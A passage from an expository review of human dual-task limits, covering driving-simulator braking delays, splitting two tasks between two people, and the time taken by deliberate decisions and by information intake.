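Other tasks can slow braking for much longer. In *Effect of additional tasks on the reaction time of braking responses*, Stojan, Bock and colleagues (2024) asked 120 healthy older people to follow a car in a simulator while typing three-digit numbers and giving arguments on public issues. On average, the lead car braked 11.5 seconds after the last of these tasks. People took 1.45 seconds to release the accelerator, compared with 0.77 seconds when they were only driving. At 65 miles an hour, a car would travel about 65 feet in the extra time, four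 times the distance in the 2006 study.

The PRP cannot explain a delay that occurs so long after the other task. Stojan and colleagues suggest that people were keeping the rules for several tasks in mind, which placed more demands on their control of attention. The delay was shorter when the car in front was closer, so people could partly overcome it when they needed to respond urgently. Some of the delay may also reflect drivers' expectations, since people with several things to do may be less ready for a particular one.

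The braking experiments show that the PRP affects a familiar action in a realistic task. But each measured one braking response after a task other than braking, while the joystick experiments measured a second correction to the same object. The braking experiments therefore don't show how soon a driver who has just corrected a skid can correct it again.

### Dividing two tasks between two people

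If one person is slow because they have to choose two responses, a second person might remove the delay. Liepelt and Prinz (2011), in *How two share two tasks*, tested this by showing two digits, one above the other, 0 to 1,000 milliseconds apart. People pressed a key to show whether a digit was larger or smaller than five. Either one person responded to both digits, or two people sat side by side and responded to one each. For comparison, some people sat alone and responded to only one of the digits, although both appeared.

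In the first experiment, with 33 students, the researchers gave the upper digit priority and asked for the response to it first. Dividing the tasks between two people did not remove the kind of delay usually found when one person does both. The person responsible for the lower digit was slower with a partner than alone, by 239 milliseconds when the digits appeared together, by 101 when they were 100 milliseconds apart and by 87 when they were 300 apart. There was no difference when they were 1 second apart.

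In the second experiment, 22 other students gave both digits equal priority. The person responsible for the lower digit was now no slower with a partner than alone. When the digits appeared together, one person doing both tasks was still 371 milliseconds slower to respond to the lower digit than the second member of a pair. The difference fell to 28 milliseconds when the digits appeared 1 second apart.

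A second person can therefore remove the extra delay, but only if neither has to wait for the other. The first experiment also shows that a rise in reaction time at shorter intervals does not prove there is a bottleneck inside one brain. Liepelt and Prinz think the second person was monitoring the first, as the instructions encouraged, and they favour a similar explanation for at least some of the delay in a single person.

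Their second experiment does not settle that question. If the delay came only from the instructions, giving the two tasks equal priority should have removed it when one person did both, but it did not. However, that person also had to use both hands and may have had to move their eyes from one digit to the other, which could have added to the delay. The participants also had much less practice than the students who eventually learned to do two tasks together with almost no loss.

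Each participant in this experiment had a separate digit, so the experiment did not include a problem that arises when two people correct the same process. If a dot is 10 millimetres from its target and both people see the error and fully correct it, the dot overshoots by 10 millimetres, but if one waits to see what the other does, the delay returns. Dividing the work is more promising when the process has separate parts, for example when one person can steer while the other controls the speed.

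### Slower, deliberate decisions

A refractory duration of a fraction of a second can set a minimum time between decisions, but it does not predict how long a decision takes. In a driving study by Asuako, Stojan and colleagues (2025), in *Multitasking*, young adults took about 3 seconds to begin typing a three-digit number and about 6 seconds to begin giving an argument for or against something such as electric vehicle use. These times include the 3 to 5 seconds it took to present the task. Asuako and colleagues put the end of the PRP at an interval of about 400 milliseconds. One response per interval would be 150 responses a minute, but a person who needs 6 seconds for each argument can begin only ten a minute.

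The extra time goes into understanding the question, remembering relevant facts and comparing options. The same central limit may affect some of these steps. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, concluded that the bottleneck applies to choosing actions and probably to retrieving memories in general. If a decision required 20 such steps in sequence, at 300 milliseconds each, it would take 6 seconds, and 200 steps would take a minute. A joystick experiment cannot show how many steps a decision needs or how long each one lasts.

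How often people can correct a process also depends on how much information they must take in. Zheng and Meister describe a record Rubik's cube solve in which the competitor inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, then solved it blindfolded. The cube has so many possible arrangements that identifying one takes about 65 bits, so the competitor took in roughly 12 bits a second. The finding that people respond late to jumps 250 milliseconds apart could not, alone, have predicted the 5.5-second inspection.

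People also often act less frequently than they could. For example, people balancing a pendulum by tapping did so when researchers asked them to wait. Waiting can be sensible with a slow process because the effect of the last correction takes time to appear. In an unstable process with a time constant of one hour, an error grows by less than 2% in a minute, so taking a minute to think makes little difference. The delay that matters in such a process is the total time the person takes to notice the change, decide what to do and act, and researchers would have to measure that time in the task itself.
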